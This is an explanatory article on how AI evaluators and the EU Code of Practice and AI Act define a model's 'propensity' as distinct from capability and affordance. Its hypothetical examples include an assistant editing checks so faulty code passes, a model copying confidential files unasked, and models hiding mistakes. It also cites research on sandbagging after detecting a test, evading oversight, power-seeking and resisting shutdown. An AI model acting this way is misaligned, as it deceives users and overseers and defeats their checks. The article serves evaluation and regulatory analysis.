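# Propensity as a term in AI regulation, codes of practice and international risk reports

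## What evaluators mean by a model's propensity

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, a model's propensity is its tendency to behave in a certain way when it could behave otherwise. Its capability is what it can do, and how well, under conditions that let it do its best. Both terms apply mainly to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models on large amounts of data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they have to test the models to find out how they behave.

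Evaluators, meaning the researchers, companies and government institutes that test AI models, were using "propensity" in this sense by 2023, and officials have since adopted the word. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) gives its own definition. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, also separates propensity from capability. The choice of word can have legal effects, because a rule based on what a model can do may cover different models from a rule based on what it tends to do, and a company needs different evidence to show that it complies.

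### Capability, propensity and affordance

A locksmith can open most front doors within a few minutes, which is a capability. Hardly any locksmith uses that skill to enter a neighbour's house, so the propensity to burgle is very low. A third term, affordance, covers the features of a setting that let someone act, such as a set of picks, an unlit street or a door without an alarm. A locksmith without picks is just as skilled and honest but cannot open the door.

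The same terms apply to a coding assistant whose user wants a faulty program to pass a set of automatic checks. The assistant may be able to repair the program or to edit the checks so that the faulty program passes, and both are capabilities. How often it edits the checks without being asked is a propensity. Permission to change the files that contain the checks is an affordance, and without it the assistant cannot cheat in this way, whatever its propensity.

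Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), defined affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment offers it. They worked at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, and they used the idea to split capability into three:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any set of affordances at all. A trained model in cold storage is absolutely capable of holding a conversation.
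- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. The model in storage has none until somebody loads it and runs it.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain for itself. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that period, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with access to the web it could find a calculator.

Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly try to measure absolute capabilities. The finer terms are useful because a developer can change what a system does in practice without retraining it, by connecting it to the internet or giving it a password. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended auditing every decision to widen a system's affordances. The same change can also reveal a propensity that earlier tests could not have shown. For example, an assistant that lacked write access to the checks could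 not have altered them, even if it was inclined to.

### Can the model do harm, and would it?

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues distinguished capability from propensity by asking to what extent a model is capable of causing extreme harm and to what extent it has the propensity to cause it. The team included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. "Extreme" meant tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Dangerous capability evaluations were to test what the model can do, and alignment evaluations what it would do. Alignment is the field's word for a model behaving as its developers intend.

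Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, including offensive hacking, persuasion, acquiring weapons and long-term planning. Alignment evaluations instead test whether the model pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, seeks power, or resists being shut down. They also test whether someone can induce it to collude with other AI systems against human interests, and whether it resists malicious users trying to access its dangerous capabilities. This last test shows that propensity includes how readily a model goes along with harmful requests, as well as what it does on its own initiative.

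*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of methods for testing AI safety, treats deception as both a capability and a propensity. The capability is the skill of composing believable falsehoods, predicting their effect and keeping track of what to withhold. The review covers the propensity separately because a model may have this skill but seldom use it. A text that lists only "deception" as a risk doesn't make clear whether it means the capability or the propensity.

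Shevlane and colleagues also gave a rule for combining the answers. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Deploying such a model would then require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended. Under this rule, capability determines whether a model is treated as highly dangerous, and evidence about propensity affects what a developer may do with such a model.

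Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research broadened the term, defining a system's propensity as its tendency to express one behaviour over another, with no reference to harm. Their example was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which usually refused politely when asked for harmful or discriminatory content. Users could still extract such content by "jailbreaking" the model, which means wording a request to get past its training. The model was therefore capable of producing the content but had a propensity not to. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals*, from January 2024, summarised the contrast as whether a model "can" do something and whether it "wants" to. The quotation marks are Apollo's own, and they are needed because the tests record behaviour rather than desire.

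Both Apollo texts still used the term "alignment evaluations" for tests of propensity. During 2024 some evaluators began to call them "propensity evaluations", partly because they were uncomfortable with the word "alignment". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong about companies' safety commitments, one participant avoided "alignment" because the word had acquired unwanted associations. That participant divided the arguments for a model's safety into "control" (the model could not do serious damage without getting caught) and "propensities" (the model is unlikely to try), and thought that the science was very far from being able to judge the propensities of powerful systems with confidence.

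Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) also prefer "propensity" as the more flexible and less loaded term in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. Their battery covers 28 propensities, and many of them, such as extraversion, risk aversion and respect for tradition, are neither good nor bad in themselves. So "propensity" can mean a tendency to cause harm or, more broadly, any systematic tendency in behaviour. Evaluators today mostly use the broader sense and specify which tendency they are testing.

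### Why the two need different tests

In a capability test, evaluators look for the model's best performance. They use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do or tends to do, and in a capability test they make elicitation as strong as they can. They try many wordings of the task, train the model further on similar tasks, connect it to tools, and let it make several attempts. The conditions can be artificial, because a single success is enough to show that the model has the capability, provided luck can be ruled out.

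Failing to find a capability is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a better method might have succeeded. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Grey and Segerie conclude that evaluations can confirm a capability but can never definitively prove its absence.

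A finding about a model's propensity has to include the conditions under which the model was tested. An evaluator who orders a model to pursue a goal by any means, and then finds that it lies, has learned something about its behaviour under that order, but not how often it lies in an ordinary week of customer service. Grey and Segerie describe propensities as the tendencies a model shows by default. To find these, the evaluator has to sample situations that resemble actual use, give the model the affordances it will actually have, and count how often the behaviour occurs.

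Apollo Research made a related distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking. Red-teaming deliberately searches for a behaviour and can show that it exists. Benchmarking estimates how likely the behaviour is on a given set of cases. Evaluators use both methods to study propensities, but only benchmarking yields a rate, and that rate applies to real use only to the extent that the cases resemble it.

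That match is hard to achieve. Early studies often just surveyed models about their preferences, but recent work, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) recounts, has moved to observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. Shevlane and colleagues had already pointed out that a model's assurance that it does not object to being shut down is no evidence of how it would behave if given a convincing opportunity to prevent it. They recommended testing models in as wide a range of settings as possible and researching how behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

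They also recommended testing in the settings most likely to expose a failure, such as honeypots, which are situations that evaluators design to tempt the model into misbehaving. Honeypots let evaluators observe rare behaviour with a manageable amount of testing. But a model that misbehaves in 5% of honeypots does not misbehave in 5% of its ordinary work, and readers may assume it does if a report gives the figure without the conditions.

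A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even when the conditions look representative to the evaluator. The essay *Stated values, revealed habits* notes that researchers have seen this more often as models have become more intelligent, and that the share of "correct" answers rises sharply when a model can tell an evaluation from deployment.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, evaluators test a model on one harmful task, copying confidential files out of a company's network. In the capability test, they tell the model to copy the files, give it suitable tools and spend weeks improving the instructions. It succeeds in 60% of runs. In the propensity test, they give the model ordinary office work on the same network and never mention the files. It starts copying them in 1 run out of 2,000.

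If a company then uses the model for a million runs like those in the propensity test, the expected number of events is

1,000,000 × 1/2,000 = 500.

A security officer can infer from the 60% figure that the model is a serious tool for someone who wants the files. The danger may be greater than the figure suggests, since better elicitation could raise it. The figure doesn't measure how often the model will start copying files unasked, and a model with the same score might do so in one run out of ten or never.

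The figure of 500 counts attempted thefts, some of which will fail. Multiplying 500 by 60% to get 300 successful thefts would be unsound, because the 60% comes from runs with special tools and carefully improved instructions. The figure also doesn't cover theft at the request of a malicious user, which the propensity test did not include.

The precision of a rate like "1 in 2,000" also depends on the number of runs. If the evaluators saw one event in 2,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 13 to about 2,800 events per million runs. Ten events in 20,000 runs give the same rate with a narrower interval, from about 240 to about 920. A small test may miss the behaviour altogether. At a true rate of 1 in 2,000, a test of 500 runs has a 78% chance of producing no events, and the evaluators need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few hundred runs without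 an event are therefore compatible with hundreds of incidents once the model is widely used.

### Frequency or disposition

Evaluators disagree about what such a rate measures, and so about whether two models with the same rate have the same propensity. Suppose that two models both start copying files in 1 run out of 2,000. Model A does so at that rate in every kind of situation. Model B does so only when it reads that its project is about to be cancelled. It reads this in 1 run out of 1,000 and copies the files in half of those runs, so its average rate is also 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000. But a company that used the models only on projects facing cancellation could expect 500 events in a million runs from model A and 500,000 from model B.

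If a propensity is a frequency, models A and B have the same propensity as long as the mix of situations stays the same. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *The case for evaluating model behaviors* describes the usual way to measure such a frequency. The evaluator chooses a distribution of environments, sets up a judge of the behaviour (often another language model with written criteria), and averages the judge's scores. The average might measure how often a model agrees with a user who has the facts wrong. The procedure is automatic, allows comparison between models and over time, and needs no theory of why a model behaves as it does. Steinhardt also expects publishing the results to have an effect, because no developer wants to top a public ranking of flattery. But some of the questions the essay proposes also ask in which situations a behaviour tends to occur, and the answers would distinguish model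 A from model B.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the average does not measure a propensity. They treat a propensity as a disposition, a stable feature of a system that shows in what the system would do under given conditions. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one varies the force and records when the glass breaks. Capabilities are also dispositions, but to measure them an evaluator has to vary the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. Measuring a propensity requires varying the incentives, such as how urgent a user's plea sounds, how well the user justifies a forbidden request, or whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation.

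In their notation the thing to measure is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the context and the fixed properties θ of the system. The notation also shows how the two views connect. A frequency is this probability averaged over some mix of contexts:

rate = Σ w(π) × p(v | π, θ),

where w(π) is the share of runs in which context π occurs. Change the shares and the rate changes, although the model is the same. Model A has a flat curve and model B a steep one, and a single average hides the difference.

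Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the fault with a cup of tea. Someone without a thermometer tests it with eight makeshift indicators: tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond, so the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were available. They consider red-teaming no better, because it samples a tiny region of contexts chosen to be provocative.

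The main objection to the dispositional view is practical, because nobody yet knows which cues most strongly bring out behaviour such as deception, or how to measure the strength of a moral justification on a scale. Voudouris and colleagues largely concede this, and their own examples are toy illustrations. Some researchers pursue a similar aim statistically, treating a propensity as a hidden trait that can be estimated from many answers, as in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

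The measure a regulator needs depends on the decision. An average rate is the right figure for predicting incidents when a model's future use will resemble the test. It is a poor guide when a company adds a tool, enters a new market or gives the model more freedom, and rules on advanced AI constantly have to deal with such changes. In those cases, how the rate varies with conditions matters more, even if evaluators can only estimate this roughly from a few deliberately varied conditions.

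Both camps also need to specify what has the propensity. Sharkey and colleagues attribute propensities to whole AI systems, including the standing instructions that a company adds to a model. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind safety filters to a glass in a protective box, which prevents breakage without making the glass less fragile. A usable statement of propensity therefore has to specify the behaviour, the system and the conditions as well as the rate.

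### Official texts and their legal force

The texts that govern or advise on advanced AI, and that may or may not meet this standard, fall into five kinds:

- **The EU's AI Act** (2024) is a regulation and binding law.
- **The EU Code of Practice**, whose Safety and Security chapter deals with propensities, is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act.
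- **International expert documents**, chiefly the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, have no binding force.
- **State laws in California and New York** bind the developers they cover once they are in force.
- **Companies' own safety frameworks and model reports** are commitments and disclosures that each company writes for itself. They bind it only as far as a law or contract makes them do so.

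## How the EU Code of Practice defines and lists propensities

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code deals with systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code agree to look for possible sources of systemic risk in their models. Appendix 1.3 of the chapter lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources, such as the number of users.

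Working groups led by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and ten other independent experts wrote three drafts of the Code. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November 2024 and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), dates from July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its English text online.

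### The definition

Appendix 1.3.2 describes model propensities as encompassing "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and gives no further definition. The chapter's Glossary defines terms such as "deception" and "model elicitation", but not propensity, capability or affordance. The AI Act, whose definitions take priority over the Glossary's, defines "high-impact capabilities" but not propensity.

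Evaluators' concept of a propensity implies that the model had an alternative, since Sharkey and colleagues defined it as a tendency to express one behaviour over another. The Code's description does not include this condition. For example, a model may regularly lose track of clauses in long contracts because it cannot process that much text at once. Evaluators would record this as a limit on its capability, but under Appendix 1.3.2 it could also count as a propensity, because it is a "pattern" that the model tends to exhibit.

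The ten items are also a minimum, because the Glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set, which is the least that a term requires and indicates further items. If a signatory finds another propensity that could contribute to a systemic risk, such as a tendency to flatter users, it cannot ignore it merely because the appendix doesn't list it.

The definition's history helps explain why it is so broad. The November draft defined propensities as "model characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk", which covers any risky property of a model that isn't a capability. In December the drafters kept this definition and added the words about inclinations or tendencies. In March they deleted the older wording but kept items that fit it better than they fit the new wording.

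### From seven items to ten

The table follows each item through the four versions. The numbers are those of the final list.

| Item | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Misalignment with human intent and/or values | "and/or" becomes "and" | "and" becomes "or" | Two items: misalignment with human intent, and misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights) |
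| 3 | Tendency to deceive | "Deceive" in quotation marks | Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive) | Unchanged |
| 4 | Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" | Unchanged | Adds producing misinformation and obscuring sources of information |
| 5 | Bias | Discriminatory bias | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 6 | Lack of reliability and security | Unchanged | Lack of performance reliability | Unchanged |
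| 7 | Absent | Lawlessness | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 8 | "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, and "power-seeking" | Unchanged | Only "harmful" resistance counts | Unchanged |
| 9 | "Colluding" with other AI models/systems to do so | "To do so" deleted | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 10 | Absent | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The drafters never removed a whole item from the list of propensities. Their largest deletion was "security", which they cut in March 2025 when they added "lack of infrastructure security" to the list of affordances. The list of propensities gained a tenth item in July only because they split misalignment in two.

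The November draft called the list "Dangerous model propensities". RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a law firm's note for clients, treated dangerous propensities as attributes that help decide whether a model falls into the regulated category. The draft instead presented them as sources of risk in models already in that category, and the AI Act's classification test refers to capabilities and impact. In December the drafters dropped "dangerous" from the headings for both capabilities and propensities. Their note on the changes explains that capabilities are not risks in themselves, but it doesn't mention propensities.

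Over the same months, the drafts added the word in more places and then removed it from some of them. The November draft allowed less thorough measures for a new model with the same "high-impact capabilities" as models that companies had already deployed safely. To qualify under the December draft, the new model had to have the same "capabilities and propensities" as those models. The December draft also attributed one systemic risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, directly to "model propensities".

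In March the drafters removed discrimination from the main list of systemic risks. They explained that other parts of the AI Act or other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. The March text still used "propensity" in its descriptions of harmful manipulation and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system). The final text omits the word from both descriptions. Its entry on loss of control mentions misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking in one sentence without stating which are capabilities and which are propensities.

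### How well the ten items fit the evaluators' meaning

The third item, a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", is the closest to what evaluators mean by "propensity", because it presupposes that the model can do something and concerns whether the model does it. But the item is so general that it overlaps with several others, such as collusion and power-seeking, which are also harmful uses of capabilities.

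Hallucination and discriminatory bias fit the term "propensity" well because evaluators can express both as rates. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the model makes up answers to 40 and answers "I don't know" to the other 60. The missing knowledge is a limit on capability, but the 40% rate of made-up answers is a propensity, because the model could have answered "I don't know" every time.

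Measuring a model's tendency towards bias requires comparing two rates. If a model recommends 300 of 1,000 job applicants for interview, but only 240 when the evaluator changes only the names on the applications, the gap of six percentage points measures the tendency. The size of the gap isn't enough to determine whether it is "discriminatory" in law.

The eighth item combines quite different behaviours. Power-seeking and resistance to goal modification are standard subjects of propensity tests. "Goal-pursuing", however, describes any assistant that works through a task, and it becomes a source of risk only if the goal is wrong or the model pursues it too far. The word "harmful", which the drafters added in March, excludes some desirable resistance to goal modification, such as when a model keeps to its safety training despite a malicious user's attempts to talk it out of it.

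An evaluator can't identify misalignment with human intent from a model's behaviour alone, because it depends on the standard the behaviour is judged against. A model that copies a company's files to another server is following human intent if an administrator asked for a backup, but not if nobody did. The Code doesn't specify whose intent counts, and people's intentions conflict. A model that refuses to write a threatening letter acts against its user's intent but probably in line with its developer's. Before measuring how often a model acts against human intent, the evaluator has to choose whose intent counts and what standard to apply.

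Separating this item from misalignment with human values was therefore an improvement. A model that writes the threatening letter follows its user's intent but disregards the recipient's interests, and the earlier, combined item blurred that difference. The example in the values item, disregard for fundamental rights, also gives evaluators a more definite standard than "human values", because the EU has a written Charter of Fundamental Rights.

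"Lack of performance reliability" is the poorest fit in the Code's list of propensities. Capability includes how well a model performs, and consistency is part of performing well. If a model solves a type of engineering problem in 90 of 100 attempts, evaluators would normally count the ten failures in its capability score. The exception is when a model could have done better but held back, for instance because it had detected a test. That is a form of deception, which the Code deals with elsewhere.

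The last two items, collusion and mis-coordination, involve more than one model. Collusion can be a propensity of a single model if the evaluator specifies the partner and the opportunity. Mis-coordination is harder to attribute to one model. For example, two purchasing agents used by the same company may bid against each other for the same goods and drive up the price, even though each behaves as its developer intended. The tendency then belongs to the pair and to the way the company set them up, so a test of either agent alone might never show it.

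The Code's list of propensities has no separate item for a model's readiness to go along with harmful requests, which evaluators commonly test. The closest entry in the Code is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", in the list of affordances. That entry covers attacks on a model's safeguards, but a model that readily complies with harmful requests can be misused without such an attack. A signatory would have to treat this tendency as part of the third item or add it as a new one, since the ten listed propensities are a minimum.

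### Lawlessness

The seventh item, lawlessness, is unusual because it applies a legal test to a machine. A model shows this propensity if it acts "without reasonable regard to legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons" or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects.

An AI model is not a legal person and has no duties of its own to break, so the definition refers to "similarly situated persons", meaning humans in the model's place. For example, a company might use a model to manage job applications and instruct it to clear a backlog. The model then deletes several hundred old files that the company has to keep by law. A human clerk in the same post would have had a duty to keep them, so the deletion is relevant under the first half of the definition. Under the second half, an evaluator would consider the applicants, who may need the files to challenge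 a rejection.

The standard is "reasonable regard" for the law, which is different from compliance. It resembles the standard in negligence law, where a court asks how a reasonable person would have behaved in the circumstances. If the model had checked for a retention rule and found an ambiguous one, it might have broken the law while showing reasonable regard for it. Another model might comply by luck, keeping the files without considering the law.

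Evaluators can count unlawful acts much more easily than they can judge regard for the law. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the "latent propensity" of AI agents to take illegal actions under EU law. They gave agents harmless requests that could lead to unlawful actions, then checked the agents' use of software tools against a rubric based on the legislation to calculate the rate of illegal actions. They also tested whether agents complied more often when their instructions included the relevant legal text and an order to obey it. This comparison comes closer to measuring regard for the law, because it tests whether knowing the law changes what an agent does.

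The definition first appeared in the December draft, and the final text repeats it almost word for word. None of the drafts gives a source for it, and the drafters' note on their December changes to the list of risks doesn't mention the definition.

The most similar academic proposal is "law-following AI", by O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) in the *Fordham Law Review*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarises it as a plan to make legal compliance an overriding design objective for advanced AI agents, which would bear legal duties without having the full rights of legal persons. The proposal and the Code both apply human legal duties to systems that aren't persons, but the proposal would give AI agents actual duties, whereas the Code uses hypothetical duties only to assess risk.

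The article came out in 2025, after the definition was in the draft, so the published version can't be its source. The idea may have reached the drafters in some earlier form. Any of the 354 submissions they received on the November draft could have suggested the item. The similarity is a reason to look for a connection but doesn't show that there was one.

### Deception and other pairs

The drafts list some behaviours both as capabilities, meaning things a model can do, and as propensities, meaning things it tends to do. Deception is the clearest case. The November draft listed "persuasion, manipulation, and deception" as capabilities and a "tendency to deceive" as a propensity. The December draft removed deception from the capabilities, leaving it only as a propensity. The March draft restored it as one of the "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and rewrote the propensity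 as a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

The March version, which the final text keeps, is the best of the three because its lists require a signatory to consider a model's skill at deception separately from its tendency to deceive. Under the December version, a signatory could have concluded that a model highly skilled at deception mattered little if it seldom deceived anyone, even though a malicious user could direct that skill at other people and a later version of the model might use it more often.

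The Glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviour that evades oversight. Its example is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately performs below its ability. Deception is not defined there as a capability or a propensity, but the word "systematically" suggests a repeated pattern, which is closer to a propensity than to a capability.

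The first part of the entry also doesn't require any purpose. A model that consistently gives the wrong date for an election because of an error in its training data systematically produces false beliefs. On a literal reading this is deception, although the Code's item on hallucination and misinformation describes it better. The second part of the entry, which refers to goals and evading oversight, is much closer to what evaluators usually test for.

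Other capabilities match the listed propensities less closely. The capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights clearly correspond to the propensity to disregard such rights, and long-horizon planning goes with "goal-pursuing". But the capability "to evade human oversight", new in March, has no matching propensity. A signatory that wants to record how often its model tries to evade oversight has to use the third item or the Glossary's entry on deception. Separating capability from propensity is particularly important here, because a model that could evade oversight but never tries needs different safeguards from one that tries often but isn't good at it.

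### Elicitation and the attainable range

The Glossary defines "model elicitation" as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Its purpose is to accurately measure the full range of these "that can likely be attained".

This is a sensible way to test capabilities, because a determined user could supply the same tools and further training as the evaluator.

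When an evaluator measures a propensity, the enhancement may create the behaviour being measured. Suppose models C and D both keep accounts for small businesses. In ordinary work, model C hides its own mistakes in 1 task out of 1,000 and model D in 100 out of 1,000. An evaluator then trains both on examples of assistants that hide mistakes, and afterwards each does so in 950 tasks out of 1,000. Their highest attainable rates are equal, but before that training model D was a hundred times more likely to hide a mistake from a customer. Further training can produce many behaviours in many models, so an evaluator learns little about any one model from a maximum obtained this way.

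In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, p(v | π, θ), π stands for the context and θ for the properties of the system. An evaluator who changes the instructions or the tools changes π, and learns how the same model behaves in other conditions. Further training is a problem because it changes θ, so the result describes a different model from the one the company plans to sell.

The capability test came to include propensities over successive drafts. In the November draft, the relevant passage was titled "Capability elicitation" and aimed to avoid underestimating capabilities. The December draft renamed it "Model elicitation" and added propensities and effects. It kept further training among the suggested methods and added the ability to disable safeguards. Under the March draft, which went furthest, evaluators were to elicit "the upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities,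 propensities, and effects".

The December and March drafts warned that elicitation might increase harmful propensities, and required stronger security in that case. They treated this change as a danger during testing and did not discuss how it affects the measurement. The final text drops the words "upper limit" from its passage on elicitation but adds the Glossary entry, which refers to enhancement.

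A good defence of the final wording is that a "full range" includes its lower end as well as its maximum. An evaluator who reports how often a model hides mistakes in easy work, under time pressure and with no supervisor present has measured something close to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend. The phrase "and/or" also allows evaluators to enhance capabilities in one test and leave propensities unchanged in another.

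Appendix 3.2 supports this reading. It requires signatories to match both the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers and the expected use of the model, for instance by giving the model the tools it is expected to have in use. The first requirement suits tests of what a malicious user could achieve, and the second suits tests of how the model will behave for ordinary customers. The Code also requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A rate of 950 in 1,000 from a specially trained version of model C would not meet that standard as an estimate of the original's behaviour.

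Modified versions of a model also matter in their own right. In the Glossary, "model" can cover several versions of the same model, including versions trained for another purpose and versions with few or no safeguards. If customers can easily train a model to hide mistakes, a regulator has good reason to want to know. And if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, evaluators need some form of elicitation to see how it would otherwise behave.

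On the best reading of the Code, a signatory would separately report the rate in expected use, the rates under deliberately difficult conditions and the rate after further training. The Code permits this but doesn't clearly require it. A signatory that merged them into one figure could cite the Glossary's definition of elicitation in support, though it might have trouble showing external validity.

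### Where the drafters got the term

The Code's terms seem to come from research on AI evaluation. Sharkey and colleagues used capability, propensity and affordance together in 2023, a year before the first draft of the Code used the same three terms. The Code uses affordance much more broadly. Sharkey and colleagues used the term for the resources and opportunities that a system's environment offers it, whereas the Code's list of affordances and other sources also includes the number of business users and the balance between attackers and defenders.

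Some of the items are close to the work of Shevlane and colleagues, and so much overlap in a short text is unlikely to be a coincidence. Their alignment evaluations covered whether models pursue their own goals, seek power, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems. The November draft put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and resistance to goal modification into one item and "colluding" into the next. Its heading "Dangerous model capabilities" also matches the earlier paper's term for tests of what a model can do, and "situational awareness" is in both lists of capabilities.

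Other items come from a different source, which partly explains the poor fit. Recital 110 of the AI Act, the part of the preamble that explains systemic risk, lists reliability, fairness and security among the model properties that influence such risk, and also mentions alignment with human intent. The November draft's "lack of reliability and security", "bias" and "misalignment with human intent" correspond to these. The drafters seem to have needed a place for factors the legislators had already named, and a category for characteristics "beyond capabilities" was broad enough to include them.

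The drafts' citations don't settle the matter, because their introductions refer to the "evolving literature" on AI governance without naming the works behind the list of propensities. Elsewhere, the drafts do credit sources. The December draft names four international documents that the drafters consulted when selecting systemic risks, including an interim version of the International AI Safety Report. The March draft credits the 2025 edition of that report for its definitions of "fully open" and "open-weight" models. But "propensity" never had a Glossary entry where a source could be credited in the same way, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence either way.

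A more direct link is that Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung co-authored the paper by Shevlane and colleagues and also appear on the title page of the final chapter. Bengio is listed as chair of Working Group 3 and Anderljung as a vice-chair of Working Group 4. At least two of the people responsible for the text were therefore familiar, from their own earlier work, with the distinction between what a model can do and what it would do.

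But neither Bengio nor Anderljung led the group most directly responsible for the list. That was Working Group 2, whose task was to identify and assess systemic risks. Matthias Samwald led it, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Bengio's group dealt with technical safeguards and Anderljung's with governance. The groups worked closely together and hundreds of outside participants commented on the drafts, so the term could have entered the list in several ways.

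The drafters very likely took the word and several of the items from evaluation research, but the evidence doesn't show that they took them from one paper or meant to adopt the evaluators' definition. The Code requires readers to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and gives research papers no special authority over the meaning of its terms. A signatory can therefore reasonably consult evaluation research when deciding how to test for power-seeking or collusion, but can't use it to argue that poor reliability is a matter of capability and so doesn't belong on the list.

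## What a propensity finding triggers under EU law, compared with a capability finding

Under the AI Act, evidence about a model's capabilities can bring it under the EU's rules on systemic risk, but evidence about its propensities alone can't. The difference is smaller for models that the rules already cover. A company that has signed the Code has to report its model's propensities to the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) and consider them when deciding whether to sell the model. But the clauses on protecting a model from theft and on when a company can skip outside tests depend entirely or mainly on capabilities.

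### How a model comes under the rules

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

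Under Article 51, these capabilities determine which models the systemic-risk rules cover. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 51*, a model is covered if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" these. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the text as of 27 July, shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still classifies models by their capabilities.

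The reasoning is in the Act's preamble, where *Recital 111* (Future of Life Institute) states that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities" and describes training computation as one way to approximate those capabilities. Computation is a much poorer guide to propensities. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and produce models that lie at very different rates, and either developer can later change that rate with further training that adds little to the total computation.

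The word "propensity" doesn't appear in Article 3(64), Article 3(65), the classification test in Article 51(1) or recital 111. Recital 110 comes closer to the idea by mentioning reliability and fairness. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", while the other factors only "influence" them. The legislators evidently knew that a model's behaviour affects the risk, but they didn't make it part of the test for which models to regulate.

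The Commission's power to designate models follows the same pattern, because the Annex XIII criteria it has to consider don't include how a model tends to behave. The criteria (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya) include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

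The word "impact" in Article 51 may give the Commission limited room to designate a model based on its behaviour alone. If a model of average ability regularly gave dangerous medical advice to tens of millions of users, the Commission could argue that its impact equals that of a more capable model. The Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives some support to this view by including risks from "other models that have an equivalent impact". It also lists unintended problems in controlling autonomous models as an example of systemic risk. But Article 3(65) would still require the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider would have good grounds to challenge such a designation.

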